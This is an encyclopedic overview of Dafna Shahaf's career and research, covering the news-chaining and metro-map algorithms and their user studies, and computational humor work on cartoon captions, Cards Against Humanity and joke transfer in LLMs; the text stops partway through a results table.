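# Dafna Shahaf: career and research, from maps of the news to humor and analogy

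## Education, posts, collaborators and awards

Dafna Shahaf is a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where she runs the Hyadata Lab. She works in data mining, the search for useful patterns in collections of data too large for anyone to read. She first became known for algorithms that link news articles into stories, and then for "metro maps" of whole topics, in which each line is a storyline and lines cross where storylines meet. From about 2015 she also worked on humor, and soon afterwards on analogy and creativity, all of which people recognize immediately but find very hard to define for a computer. Her page on csauthors, an online bibliography, lists at least 67 publications between 2006 and 2025.

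Shahaf's early work aimed to help people see how news articles fit together. In *Connecting the dots between news articles* (2010), Shahaf and Guestrin wrote that scientists, intelligence analysts and web users all struggle to keep up with each day's new material, and warned that people with this much data easily miss the big picture. Search engines help only in part. A search for "Greek debt" returns plenty of articles about the crisis, but the reader still has to work out how the austerity plans, the riots and Germany's role relate to one another. In her doctoral thesis, *Automatic Generation of Issue Maps* (2012), Shahaf argued that complex stories branch, have side stories and intertwine, and that search tools are poorly suited to exploring them.

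A program's map of the news, such as one of the Greek debt crisis, can't be checked against an answer key. Shahaf and her co-authors therefore rely on user studies, which test a system by measuring how people perform with it or how they judge what it produces. Her thesis already includes several, which she called pilot studies, and she kept using the method in her later work on jokes and inventions.

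### Tel Aviv and Illinois

Shahaf earned a B.Sc. at Tel Aviv University and then an M.S. at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, according to the biography for her Microsoft talk *The Aha! Moment*. At Illinois she worked with Eyal Amir, a specialist in artificial intelligence. *Dafna Shahaf*, her page in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists four papers they wrote together from 2006 and 2007, one of them also with Allen Chang. Three of the four are about programs that must learn about or keep track of a world they can only partly observe.

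The fourth, *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007), is unlike the others and, in hindsight, the most suggestive. Researchers had long used "AI-complete" as a half-joking label for any problem so hard that solving it would amount to building a human-level intelligence. Shahaf and Amir tried to turn the label into a proper classification. University of Illinois' *Hard Problems for Artificial Intelligence, Easy Problems for Humans*, a description of Amir's research project from the same period, has a good example of what they wanted to capture. A person who looks at a picture of a chair can tell at once whether the scene makes sense, with the chair on the ground and someone sitting in it, or whether the chair is hanging in mid-air. This was very hard for computers of the time. The usual theory of computation, which counts the steps a machine needs, does not account for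 how easy it is for people.

Their remedy was to put a person inside the model. The standard abstract computer is the Turing machine, and theorists sometimes give it an "oracle", a black box that the machine may consult for answers. Shahaf and Amir made the oracle human. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who later worked on the same question, sets out the formal version in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*. Treat a yes-or-no problem as a language L, meaning the set of all inputs for which the right answer is "yes". The simplest human oracle is then a set of languages,

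H ⊆ {Lᵢ | Lᵢ ⊆ Σ*},

where Σ* stands for all possible strings of symbols, and the person decides any language in H in a single step. Real people are slower and less reliable than that, so the paper has further versions. One pairs each language with a function fᵢ, so that the person needs time fᵢ(|x|) to answer a question x of length |x|. In another the person is right only with probability pᵢ. A last one adds a utility function uᵢ, because people do better work when someone pays them.

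With this scheme, one can ask how much effort any problem takes from the machine and how much from the person. One can also compare problems by converting one into another. For instance, text-to-speech software turns any written question into a spoken one, so anyone who can solve speech understanding can also solve written language understanding, and speech must be at least as hard. Shahaf and Amir hoped the scheme would help tell human users from automated ones and make progress in AI measurable across the field instead of problem by problem.

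In 2003, Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues defined the hardness of an AI problem partly by whether the AI community agrees that it is hard. Yampolskiy notes that this is a definition by democratic consensus and that it leaves out how long a solution takes. Shahaf and Amir's later definition doesn't depend on such agreement, but someone must still specify what the human oracle can decide, how fast and how reliably. That is an empirical question about particular people, which a theory of computation can do little to answer.

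The person in the model, who answers for a fee and is sometimes wrong, closely resembles what researchers now call a crowd worker, someone who is paid to do small tasks online, usually alongside many others. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the best-known marketplace for such work, was founded to pay people for tasks that programs of the day could not do. Shahaf returned to the subject in 2010 in a paper with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research on markets that divide tasks between people and machines. Her later research on analogy regularly used crowd workers.

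### Carnegie Mellon

Shahaf wrote her Ph.D. in the School of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, under Carlos Guestrin, who works on machine learning. They published their first two joint papers in 2009. One is a technical paper on learning probabilistic models. The other, "Turning down the noise in the blogosphere", written with Khalid El-Arini and Gaurav Veda, is the first in her list of publications to address information overload. The paper on connecting news articles followed in 2010, and the metro maps in 2012.

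The thesis is dated September 2012. Guestrin chaired the committee, and the other members were Manuel Blum, the theorist behind the 2003 definition; Christos Faloutsos, a data-mining researcher; Horvitz; and Jon Kleinberg of Cornell, best known for work on networks. The committee's mix of fields reflects the thesis, which treats a loosely human question (what makes a good story, or a good map?) as an optimization problem with mathematical guarantees. The chapters on method are followed by two case studies, one on news and one on scientific papers, and then a chapter of open questions and criticism. One question in that chapter is how to quantify surprise, which Shahaf was still working on years later in papers on picking out surprising trivia from Wikipedia and quirky pieces of science.

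Several people Shahaf thanks in the acknowledgments later co-authored papers with her. She thanks Aniket Kittur, a Carnegie Mellon researcher on how people and computers work together, "for putting my research in a broader context". Their first joint paper on analogy came out four years later. She also thanks the theorist Yossi Azar and the mathematician Eyal Lubetzky. In 2018 she published a paper with both of them, Horvitz and Yuval Peres on how a search engine should decide which web pages to revisit.

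### Stanford, Microsoft and Jerusalem

She went from Pittsburgh to Stanford as a postdoctoral fellow. There, she and Jure Leskovec, who studies large networks, extended the maps so that readers could zoom in and out.

Shahaf's second project at Stanford is much less well known. In her talk *The Aha! Moment*, she described a system that finds gaps in medical knowledge and recommends research directions "that are both novel and promising". It is hard to meet both conditions, because most connections that nobody has studied are nonsense, and the easiest way to find a promising one is to pick something many researchers are already working on. Shahaf announced a mathematical formulation of the problem and efficient methods for solving it, and reported that user studies of her two projects showed people gaining insight efficiently. The talk's abstract gives no figures, and no title in dblp's list,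 which runs to May 2024, obviously matches the project, so it is unclear how well the system worked. A May 2025 paper, "InterFeat", has a similar aim and presents an automated pipeline for finding interesting hypotheses in biomedical data.

Shahaf also held a postdoctoral post at Microsoft Research, according to O'Reilly's conference biography, *Dafna Shahaf* (2018). The post seems to have been short, since Hebrew University's profile of her, *Dafna Shahaf* (2021), describes it as a brief stint after Stanford.

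Shahaf probably returned to Israel and took up her Jerusalem post in about 2015, but this date is a reconstruction and could be off by a year. According to her university profile, which is dated March 2021, she had returned "about two years ago". That would mean 2019, which cannot be right, because O'Reilly already listed her as an assistant professor at the Hebrew University in October 2018, and she signed Hope, Chan and colleagues (2017), *Accelerating Innovation Through Analogy Mining*, with a Hebrew University address. The profile text must be older than its date. It mentions her work on trivia, which first circulated in December 2016, so it was probably written in about 2017, two years after a return in about 2015. Joint papers from 2016 with Tom Hope, who was also at the Hebrew University, fit that date.

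She is now a professor. HUJI AI Hub's *Data Science*, an undated university page, lists her as "Prof.", a title that Israeli universities give to both associate and full professors. According to the page, her lab aims to use data to make sense of the world and, in particular, to let computers "augment human cognition in novel ways". Her 2012 thesis also fits that description.

### Collaborators

Guestrin was her closest collaborator up to 2015, when they published an overview of the maps with Horvitz and Leskovec under the name "information cartography". Horvitz has worked with her the longest of the senior figures, publishing with her from 2009 to 2018 on subjects as varied as the maps, task markets and web crawling. Shahaf wrote her first paper on humor, a 2015 study of cartoon captions, with Horvitz and Robert Mankoff, then the cartoon editor of *The New Yorker*. It is her only paper with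 Mankoff in dblp's list, but she has continued to work on humor ever since.

Shahaf's work on analogy was done with a steadier team of Kittur, Joel Chan and Hope. The four first published together at a 2016 workshop, and papers by some or all of them continued into 2024. When the project began, Chan was at Carnegie Mellon with Kittur, and Hope was working with Shahaf. Hope and Shahaf also wrote papers by themselves on how to train a classifier from rough comparisons between groups when nobody has labeled the individual examples.

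Her students have influenced much of the lab's later direction. Chen Shani, who did her Ph.D. under Shahaf, worked on humor and playfulness, including playful requests to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Oren Sultan has written with Shahaf on analogies between situations and processes, Moran Mizrahi on recipes and newly coined Hebrew words, and Ronen Tamari on how programs come to understand text. In the more recent of these papers, the main tool and often the object of study is the large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict and generate language. In 2023, Shani, Shahaf and Jilles Vreeken published work on improving how such models handle concepts. By 2025, LLMs were central to the lab's work on creativity.

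### Awards and grants

Shahaf's two best-known prizes come from KDD, a leading data-mining conference. She won its best research paper award in 2010, the year of her paper with Guestrin on connecting news articles. In 2017, *Accelerating Innovation Through Analogy Mining* won both the Best Paper and the Best Student Paper awards, as Carnegie Mellon University (2017) announced. IJCAI, an international conference on artificial intelligence, then ran a short version under the same title (Hope, Chan and colleagues, 2018) in a track for the best papers of its sister conferences. Winning for work on chains of news articles and, seven years later, for work on analogies is decent evidence that changing subject did not hurt her standing with her peers.

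Shahaf received several honors as a student and postdoc. Microsoft Research supported her doctorate with a PhD Fellowship and a Graduate Women's Scholarship, which she acknowledges in her thesis. By the time of her Stanford talk, she also had a Siebel Scholarship and a Magic Grant, which her biography for the talk describes as a grant for innovative ideas.

O'Reilly also lists an "IJCAI Early Career Award", which was more likely an invitation to speak than a prize. Shahaf's 2016 IJCAI paper, "A Hard Look at Soft Concepts", has four pages and a single author, which is the format of the conference's Early Career Spotlight, a series of invited talks by younger researchers.

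Shahaf received the largest sum from the European Research Council, which gave her a Starting Grant in its 2019 call for a project called SIAM. According to the European Union's public record of the project, CORDIS's *Boosting discoveries through automation of analogy-finding*, SIAM aims to automate the search for analogies in patents and scientific papers, and the EU's contribution is €1,373,057.

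## Linking news articles and drawing metro maps

### Chains of articles

In 2010, Shahaf and Guestrin worked on a program that would take two news articles and find a chain of other articles explaining how the first led to the second. A reader may vaguely remember that the fall in house prices in 2007 was connected to the American health-care debate of 2009. The program should fill in the events between them, such as the mortgage crisis and the bank bailout.

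Linking each article to the ones most similar to it and taking the shortest path can produce an incoherent chain. Shahaf and Guestrin tried this method with an article from January 1998 about the Clinton–Lewinsky affair and one from November 2000 about the Florida recount. The path went from the affair to the antitrust case against Microsoft, an article about who would be the next Microsoft, a Palestinian plan to sell bonds on European markets, Clinton watching a Palestinian vote, and finally Florida. Each step makes sense by itself (the first two articles are both about courts), but the subject keeps changing. A better chain goes through Clinton's impeachment and acquittal, Al Gore's attempts to distance himself from Clinton, and the election campaign.

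The two chains also look different in a plot of which words occur in which articles. In the good chain, "Clinton" and "Lewinsky" appear in almost every article. In the bad one, most words last for only two articles, and some disappear and come back later. Shahaf and Guestrin designed their coherence score to reward the first pattern.

Shahaf and Guestrin score a chain of articles by its weakest transition, because one bad link spoils a story. The simplest score counts the words shared by the two articles in each transition and adds up the counts, but strong links can then hide a broken one. For example, a chain whose transitions score 5, 4 and 1 beats one whose transitions score 3, 3 and 3 on the sum, 10 to 9. When each chain is scored by its weakest transition, the second wins, 3 to 1.

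Counting shared words is also crude. An article that contains "lawyer" and "court" probably has something to do with "prosecution", even if it never uses that word. Two articles that share "judge" have more in common than two that share "page". Shahaf and Guestrin therefore replaced the count with the *influence* of one article on the next through a word w. This influence can be high even if w is in neither article.

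A chain could still hop back and forth between two topics and earn credit each time. To prevent this, they let only a few "active" words count, and each word may become active only once. A topic that disappears and returns earns nothing for its return. The full definition is

Coherence(d₁, …, dₙ) = max over activations [ min over i = 1, …, n−1 of Σ_w Influence(dᵢ, dᵢ₊₁ | w) · 1(w active in dᵢ, dᵢ₊₁) ],

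where the last factor is 1 if w is active during the transition from dᵢ to dᵢ₊₁ and 0 otherwise. In words, the program looks for the set of active words that makes the weakest transition as strong as possible.

Without limits, the best choice would be to activate every word everywhere. The program therefore limits how many words can be active over the whole chain and in each transition. In her thesis, Shahaf set these limits to 15 and 4 for chains of six or seven articles. A seven-article chain has six transitions, which gives 24 places for active words but only 15 words to fill them, so some words must carry over from one transition to the next. With a limit of 24 words, every transition could have its own, and the chain could drift as the shortest path does. Setting the two limits equal is no better, because words must then stay active along the entire chain, which favors common words,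 such as "editorial" in a chain about the O.J. Simpson trial. The actual program also lets a word be partly active, which turns scoring into a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

Influence itself was harder to define. Most existing measures followed links such as citations or hyperlinks, and the news articles had none. Shahaf and Guestrin made a network with articles on one side and words on the other, and joined each article to its words. Imagine a walker who starts at the first article and steps at random from article to word to article, with a fixed chance ε at each step of going back to the start. If the second article is closely related to the first, the walker will be there often. Now turn the word w into a dead end, which the walker can enter but not leave. The influence through w is the resulting drop:

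Influence(dᵢ, dⱼ | w) = Πᵢ(dⱼ) − Πᵢʷ(dⱼ).

Here Πᵢ(dⱼ) is the share of time that a walker starting at dᵢ spends at dⱼ, and Πᵢʷ(dⱼ) is that share when w is made a dead end. In their toy example, a walker can get from the Microsoft ruling to the Clinton article only through "judge", so the share falls to zero when that word is blocked.

The results depend a lot on ε. Shahaf compared three values on two articles about the gloves in the Simpson case. With ε = 0.25, the walker restarts about every four steps, and the most influential words included the names of a glove designer who had testified and the company that made the gloves. Much longer walks brought up words from across the Simpson coverage, such as "police", while much shorter ones hardly got beyond the words of the first article. She used 0.25 and conceded that the ideal walk length is hard to prescribe.

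The 2010 method for finding the best chain was slow and gave only an approximate answer. Shahaf and Guestrin later switched to a search that always extends the most promising partial chain. Adding an article can never raise a chain's coherence, so the search can stop once the most coherent chain found so far is a complete one. The search can take exponential time in the worst case but was much faster in practice.

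Shahaf and Guestrin tested the chains on major news stories, using more than half a million *New York Times* and Reuters articles from 1995 to 2003. They compared their method with three others: the shortest path; Google News Timeline, which arranged search results by date; and event threading, which groups articles into events and links events that depend on each other. Eighteen people compared pairs of chains without knowing which method had produced each one. Before and after reading a chain, they also rated from 1 to 5 how well they knew a story connecting its two endpoints. Shahaf and Guestrin measured improvement as a fraction of the distance to 5, so a rise from 2 to 4 counted as two-thirds.

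The new method closed more of the gap than its rivals on every story except Enron. It also scored best for coherence, and its lead was largest on stories that pass through several events, such as the one from September 11 through the war in Afghanistan to the murder of the journalist Daniel Pearl. For Enron, evenly spaced articles from Google's timeline were good enough for most readers.

Eighteen participants is a small sample, and they rated how well they felt they understood a story without being tested on it. The comparison with Google was also uneven, because its timeline searched different sources and took a search phrase instead of two articles. The researchers then picked results at regular intervals, regardless of content, and one was about a web domain that had once belonged to bin Laden's family. The comparisons with the shortest path and event threading are more informative about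 the coherence score.

### From one line to a map

A single chain of articles suits a reader who already knows where the story starts and ends. For other readers, Shahaf, Guestrin and Horvitz (2012) combined chains into metro maps in *Trains of thought*, with each chain forming one line.

Shahaf tried filling a map for the query "Bill Clinton" with the most coherent chains available and called the results discouraging. The lines were about small matters, such as Clinton's visit to Belfast, and many repeated one another. This is a weakness of coherence as a goal, since the easiest way to tell a coherent story is to stay on a tiny topic.

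The maps therefore need coverage as well. Each article d covers a word w to some degree between 0 and 1, depending on how characteristic the word is of the article. For a whole map M,

cover_M(w) = 1 − ∏_{d in M} (1 − cover_d(w)).

A map's coverage of a word is the probability that at least one of its articles covers the word, assuming each does so independently. If one article covers "austerity" to degree 0.6, a second equally good one raises the map's coverage to 0.84 and a third only to about 0.94. Because each additional article adds less, the program soon increases total coverage more by choosing an article about something else. Total coverage is the sum over all words, with more weight on words that are frequent in the collection.

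The third ingredient is connectivity, which for news is the number of pairs of lines that cross. In early trials, people were most bothered when a map lacked a connection they already knew about. For example, one map of Israel had a line on the elections and another on what the new government did, but the two didn't cross. People cared little about how or where lines crossed.

These goals conflict. The most coherent lines tend to be narrow, and the easiest way to get many crossings is to draw nearly the same line several times. Crossings also tend to reduce coverage, because an article shared by two lines counts only once. Shahaf made coherence a constraint. Each line must pass a threshold, which often admitted the top 10% of chains, and any coherence beyond that doesn't count. Among maps whose lines all pass, the program maximizes coverage, then gives up a little of it, usually 5 to 15%,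 for more crossings. Coverage comes first because a map must cover important topics to be useful, but it can be useful without crossings.

There are far too many possible lines to check one by one, so the program assembles long lines from short coherent pieces. With pieces of three articles, A–B–C and B–C–D can join to make A–B–C–D because they share two articles. If one shared article were enough, a chain that ends with a protest in Greece could continue into a chain about protests around the world, and the line would change its subject halfway. Requiring two keeps every run of three articles coherent, although a long line can still drift slowly. Longer pieces reduce the drift but take more computing time.

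The program then adds lines one at a time, choosing whichever adds the most new coverage. Finding the best set of lines exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Because coverage has diminishing returns, this greedy procedure would be guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum coverage if the program could examine every line. It can't, so it searches for good lines approximately and has a weaker guarantee. Finally, it swaps lines to add crossings.

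Readers can also change the weight of a word. Shahaf's map of the 2010 Haiti earthquake had a line about American missionaries charged with abducting children. When she lowered the weight of "abduct", a line about Haitians in the United States and immigration took its place, and the rest of the map hardly changed.

Shahaf, Guestrin and Horvitz adapted the maps to scientific papers in "Metro maps of science", also from 2012. Words alone were misleading, since papers on wireless sensors, social networks and multi-agent planning share "network", "probability" and "cost" but do not form a line of research. They instead defined influence as the probability that two papers took an idea from a common source, which the program estimates from citations. A paper covers the later papers that built on it, so a good map accounts for much of the field's subsequent work. Lines also count as connected if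 papers in one had an impact on papers in the other, because a line on the theory of a method and a line on its use in face recognition may have no papers in common.

### Testing the maps

Shahaf used 18,641 *New York Times* articles to test the news maps on three stories: the trapped Chilean miners, the Haiti earthquake and the Greek debt crisis. In the largest study, 338 workers on Mechanical Turk had ten minutes per story to answer ten factual questions. They used a map, Google News, event threading, or a plain list of the articles on the map. Comparing the map with the plain list separates the benefit of the layout from the benefit of the choice of articles.

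On Greece, the most complicated story, map users finished with more correct answers than users of Google News or event threading. On Chile, people using the lists did better, apparently because the first and last articles contained many of the answers. Map users opened 2.1 articles for each correct answer, against 3.7 for people with the same articles in a list and 5.3 for Google News users, so the layout helped people find answers. Scores were low overall. About 30% of the questions involved dates, and many workers entered the date of the article instead of the date of the event.

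A second study tested whether maps help people see the big picture. *Information Cartography* (Shahaf, Guestrin and colleagues, 2015) dates it to 2011 at Carnegie Mellon. Fifteen undergraduates each wrote one paragraph about Haiti and one about Greece, using either a map or a page of Google News results. Crowd workers then compared paragraphs from the two groups and chose the more complete and coherent one. They preferred the map user's paragraph in 72% of 294 comparisons for Greece, but in only 59% of 290 for Haiti. Most students had told the Haiti story the same way, from the earthquake to the damage and the aid. One deliberately left out American politics to be objective.

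The nearly 600 comparisons all concern the work of 15 students, so a few good writers in one group could have shifted the result. The difference between the stories is more convincing because it fits the other studies. Chains had no advantage on the Enron story and maps had none on the Chilean miners, while both did best on stories with several interwoven threads. However, Shahaf drew this conclusion only after seeing the results, and it rests on very few stories.

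The 30 graduate students in the science study had never done research on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error. They had 40 minutes to update a 1996 survey of the field by naming up to five new research directions and listing relevant papers for each. All could use Google Scholar, and 15 also had a metro map. An expert rated each paper as irrelevant, relevant or seminal without knowing how it had been found.

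| | Map and Google Scholar | Google Scholar only |
|---|---|---|
| Score for papers | 84.5% | 74.2% |
| Score for the labels given to papers | 80.2% | 71.6% |
| Seminal papers found | 1.62 | 1.2 |
| Named directions that were on a list of ten major subareas | 73.1% | 46.4% |
| Papers listed | 9.75 | 12.2 |

Map users listed fewer papers but better ones. The largest difference was in the score for research directions, which Shahaf and colleagues call recall. According to the thesis, however, this score is the fraction of a participant's directions that appeared on a list Shahaf had compiled from conference and workshop topics. Participants therefore scored higher for naming mainstream topics and lost nothing for naming only a few. The map probably helped newcomers identify the main parts of the field, but the figures do not show that they found 73% of those parts.

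The averages also cover only 26 of the 30 participants. In her thesis, Shahaf reports discarding four participants' data before grading: one had misunderstood the task and written an essay, and three had listed fewer than five papers when time ran out. The 2015 article omits this, and neither account gives the group these four were in. This matters in such a small study because, if the three slow participants had all been using the map, dropping them would make it look better than it was. The map also contained seven seminal papers, most of which the average map user missed. Shahaf found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested making important papers stand out more.

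### Larger collections and other kinds of text

The program in the thesis could handle a few thousand documents at most, and it took about 35 minutes to map 1,705 papers. At Stanford, Shahaf, Yang and colleagues introduced zoomable maps of large news collections in their 2013 paper *Information Cartography*. Each stop on these maps was a cluster of articles instead of a single article. To find the clusters, the program divides the collection into time windows and looks for groups of words that often occur together. In 2015, Shahaf and colleagues reported that the system often processed tens of thousands of documents in less than a minute.

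They also changed the third goal from counting crossings to finding the smallest number of lines that pass through all the stops, which the program does before cutting the map down to a readable size. A simple story then becomes nearly a single line, while a complicated one keeps its separate threads. The change addresses Shahaf's complaint, in the thesis's chapter of criticism, that counting crossings revealed little about the shape of a story. Their map of the 2014 Crimean crisis has three lines, for the Russian, Ukrainian and Western points of view.

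The 2015 article also maps U.S. Supreme Court decisions and *The Lord of the Rings*. Lawyers labeled each line of the court map, and their labels matched the words the program had used to judge coherence. One line they labeled "eleventh amendment, state sovereignty" had the words "immunity", "sovereignty", "amendment" and "eleventh". This is encouraging, but the lawyers saw only one map and did no research with it. The novel was harder to map because novelists trust readers to remember earlier events, while journalists keep reminding them and so repeat a story's important words. For the novel, the program had to follow the characters instead.

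This dependence on repeated words is the most basic limit of the method. It rules out very short texts such as tweets, and it favors chains of articles from the same source, which tend to use the same vocabulary. Near-duplicate articles also inflate the weight of their words and draw the map toward their topic. Someone has to tune several settings, including the coherence threshold, by hand on practice queries. In the thesis, Shahaf worried that a small change in the data could produce a very different map, since each line depends on those already chosen. By 2015, she and her co-authors had found that removing a few articles made little difference to the map, but that a small change in a query's dates could still affect it.

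Shahaf criticized the maps for treating frequent topics as important, which suits newcomers better than experts looking for a surprising connection. Line labels could also be too general, like "billion", or too specific, like the name of the Greek finance minister, which is useful only to someone who already knows the story. She hoped to learn what makes a good map from people's behavior instead of writing the formula herself, but this was still a plan in 2015.

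A large language model could now do much of what influence does here. It can recognize that two passages concern the same events even when they share few words, which would remove the need for repetition and make novels and short posts easier to handle. The rest of the design does not depend on how one compares two texts. A weakest-link rule can use any score for how well one article follows another, and a program with a better score would still need some form of coverage to avoid filling a map of Clinton's presidency with trips to Belfast.

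## Teaching computers to judge humor

### Soft concepts

For the metro maps, Shahaf first wrote down what makes a map good and then built a program to find maps that met those criteria. This is much harder for humor, because most people know at once whether a caption is funny but few could list the properties that make it so.

In *A Hard Look at Soft Concepts*, Shahaf discussed the two problems together. She used "soft concepts" to mean qualities like these, which are easier to recognize than to define. She began with the old habit of naming things that only humans can do. Chimpanzees that learned sign language disproved one such claim, and computers that won at Go and *Jeopardy!* disproved others. In 2016, people still generally thought humor and creativity were beyond computers. Shahaf argued for working on them anyway because progress would improve how people and computers work together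 and, "even more importantly", could lead to new insights about human thinking.

She applied both reasons to the maps as well as to humor, so by her own account her aim stayed the same. She called her work on the maps "axiomatic" because she had started from stated requirements such as coherence and coverage. For humor she instead proposed a "data-driven" approach, in which researchers collect possible rules and test them on data, either from experiments or from "the digital traces we all leave behind". For example, a past winner of *The New Yorker*'s caption contest advised entrants to avoid proper names, and researchers can test that advice using thousands of captions and people's opinions of them.

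### Cartoon captions

Every week the magazine printed a cartoon without a caption and invited readers to write one. A judge drew up a shortlist, the editorial staff chose three finalists, and readers voted. *Inside Jokes* (Shahaf, Horvitz and Mankoff, 2015) used all the entries for 16 cartoons, which drew between 3,562 and 6,557 captions each. Shahaf was then at Microsoft Research.

Many entrants made the same jokes. One cartoon showed a salesman with a creature that was part car and part animal, and 1,096 entrants (17%) joked about a "hybrid". More than 300 wrote that the creature ran on roadkill. This repetition was useful because captions that make the same joke differ only in how they tell it.

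To find out which captions people thought were funnier, the researchers took the three most common jokes for each of ten cartoons, and ten captions for each joke. Workers on Mechanical Turk sorted five captions at a time from funniest to least funny, so each sorting gave ten pairwise comparisons. The researchers used comparisons instead of ratings because averaging ratings treats every step on the scale as equal, and the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5.

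Shahaf and her colleagues kept a pair only if the captions were of similar length, at least five people had ranked them, and at least 80% agreed on which was funnier. Only 35% of the pairs with enough rankings met the 80% threshold, which left 754 pairs. In a second round, with captions that made different jokes, 45% met it, which left 4,184. The program's accuracy therefore describes only the clearer cases, which were a minority in both rounds.

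One feature the program used was how unexpected a caption's wording was. A simple language model, trained on web text, estimates how likely each word is after the words just before it. The caption's *perplexity* is then

Perplexity(w₁, …, w_N) = exp(−(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | preceding words)),

which is high when the model finds the words surprising. The researchers also measured readability, positive or negative sentiment, proper names and the position of the joke in the sentence.

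For captions that made different jokes, the program also needed to know something about the picture. Since no software of the time could interpret cartoons well enough, three people tagged each one with two lists of words. For an office with a stairway to heaven, the list for the ordinary setting (C) had words such as "office" and "secretary", and the list for the odd element (A) had "stairway", "sky" and "heaven". The idea comes from incongruity theory, the leading theory of humor in psychology and philosophy, which holds that people laugh when something violates their expectations. The program picked out the most distinctive phrase in the caption and compared each word j in it with both lists:

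gap(j) = | max over a in A of sim(j, a) − max over c in C of sim(j, c) |,

where sim is how close two words are in meaning. "I'm sorry, he just stepped out of the office" is close to the setting, and "Yes, you really can buy a stairway to heaven" is close to the odd element. Puns, such as one about the corporate ladder, tend to be about equally close to both and have a small gap.

When two captions made the same joke, the funnier one tended to use plainer words, read more easily and put the joke later. When the jokes differed, the clearest disadvantage was using proper names, which supports the contest winner's advice. Captions with no distinctive phrase did surprisingly well. An example of such a caption is "And the gas mileage is incredible," an ordinary sentence that is funny only next to the picture.

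The funnier captions also had slightly smaller gaps, which fits the idea that a good caption connects the setting to the odd element. But this difference may partly come from the good captions that had no joke phrase to measure. Shahaf and her co-authors retested the position of the joke using only pairs where both captions had such a phrase, but did not report the same test for the gap.

The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It picked the funnier caption 69% of the time when both made the same joke and 64% of the time when they could make different ones. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A version that used only the words in each caption scored 52% and 55%.

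The 69% is the better score, but it is weaker evidence that the program can judge humor. Both captions in those pairs make the same joke, so the program is choosing the better wording, which doesn't require understanding why a car that eats roadkill is funny.

To see how much work the program could save the judge, the researchers used a tournament to rank all the captions for each cartoon, then checked where the nine or ten that the magazine had shortlisted were in the ranking. On average, a judge would have had to read the top 55.8% of the ranking to find them all, or about 2,700 captions in a typical contest of about 4,800. A judge also can't know in advance where the last shortlisted caption will be, and in the worst contest it was 71.4% of the way down. The program was more useful near the top, where the first tenth of the ranking contained 37% of the shortlisted captions.

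### Popularity or humor?

A program that predicts what a crowd will like may have learned only what is popular, or some surface feature of popular jokes, rather than anything about humor. Shahaf and colleagues controlled for this in several ways. They compared captions of similar length, so the program couldn't score well just by choosing the shorter one. In the same-joke test, they also held the idea constant and always tested the program on cartoons it hadn't seen in training. The poor scores for words alone suggest that it hadn't just memorized a list of funny words.

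Even with these controls, the captions can differ in style, which is what most of the features measure. The program underrated "I liked the old NSA better", a caption for two office workers in a fishbowl, because it contains a proper name. It also failed to detect the reference to God in "Looks like you just missed Him", a caption for the stairway to heaven, because parts of the program ignored capital letters.

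The crowd's taste probably differed from the magazine's, too. Workers often gave puns as the reason for their choice, while the contest winner looked down on puns. Reassuringly, a program trained on the workers' choices still put the editor's shortlisted entries in the top tenth far more often than chance would.

*Cards Against AI* (Ofer and Shahaf, 2022) studies *Cards Against Humanity*, a deliberately offensive party game in which players complete a prompt, such as "TSA guidelines now prohibit ___ on airplanes", with a punchline card, such as "Goblins". In the online version, a player sees one prompt and ten punchlines and picks the funniest. Ofer and Shahaf obtained records of almost 300,000 rounds, with 581 prompts and 2,128 punchlines. These records are digital traces left by people playing for fun, not ratings from people hired to judge jokes. All ten options are punchlines from the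 same game, so a model can't predict the player's choice just by telling jokes apart from other text, such as news.

The models, none of which was an LLM, had to predict which card the player picked. The main one, built from decision trees, did twice as well as chance, but so did a rule that picked the card that had won most often, regardless of the prompt.

| Method | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 10% |
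| Most successful punchline card | 20.7% |
| Most successful combination of prompt and punchline | 15.6% |
| Trained model, prompt and punchline | 20.4% |
| Trained model, punchline only | 20.4% |
| Trained model, prompt only | 9.9% |

The prompt-only score had to be near 10%, since all ten options in a round share the same prompt. The model scored 20.4% with the punchline alone and 20.4% with the prompt added, so the prompt did not improve its predictions. It had mostly learned to pick short, crude cards. Its accuracy fell to 14.6% on punchlines that were not in its training data, so much of its success came from memorizing particular cards. Adding the order of the cards on the screen raised the score to 21.1%, the highest of all, apparently because players favored cards near the center.

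The prompt still influenced some of the players' choices. Some combinations won far more often than their punchline usually did, such as "Dying" in answer to "What makes life worth living?" But most winning combinations in the data had won only once, so the models had little chance to learn what makes a good match.

LLMs have not solved this task either. Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 4,947 rounds from the same website. The models chose the player's card 13 to 18% of the time, less often than picking the most popular card would (19.1%). They agreed with one another more often, in 21 to 45% of rounds. Four of the five chose jokes about the body much more often than people did, and all five were biased toward certain positions in the list.

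The comparison with popularity is a little unfair to the LLMs, because the popularity rule drew on more than 84,000 earlier rounds and the LLMs had no record of the players' choices. They also had to answer without reasoning step by step. Each round has only one player's choice, and nobody knows how often a second player would have agreed, so even a perfect judge of humor might not score very high. Stronger models have come out since the researchers collected the answers in early 2026.

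### One sense of humor or several?

In *One Joke to Rule them All?* (2025), Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf tested whether a program that learns to recognize one kind of joke can recognize another. They used four sets of short English texts: questions about Amazon products, "dad jokes" from Reddit, satirical and real news headlines, and one-liners. They trained two fairly small LLMs, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, to label texts as funny or not funny. They chose these models partly because their accuracy before training was 40 to 56%, close to guessing, which left room to see what the training added.

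The Reddit collection had no unfunny examples, so the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to remove the humor from some of the jokes and change as little else as possible. "Why can't milk cartons walk? Because they lactose" became a question about milk containers that "lack appendages". The researchers checked 3,000 of the rewrites by hand and found none that kept its punchline.

Mistral transferred better than LLaMA-2 overall. These are its accuracies, in percent, after training on one set:

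| Trained on | Amazon questions | Dad jokes | Headlines | One-liners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon questions | 91 | 62 | 75 | 72 |
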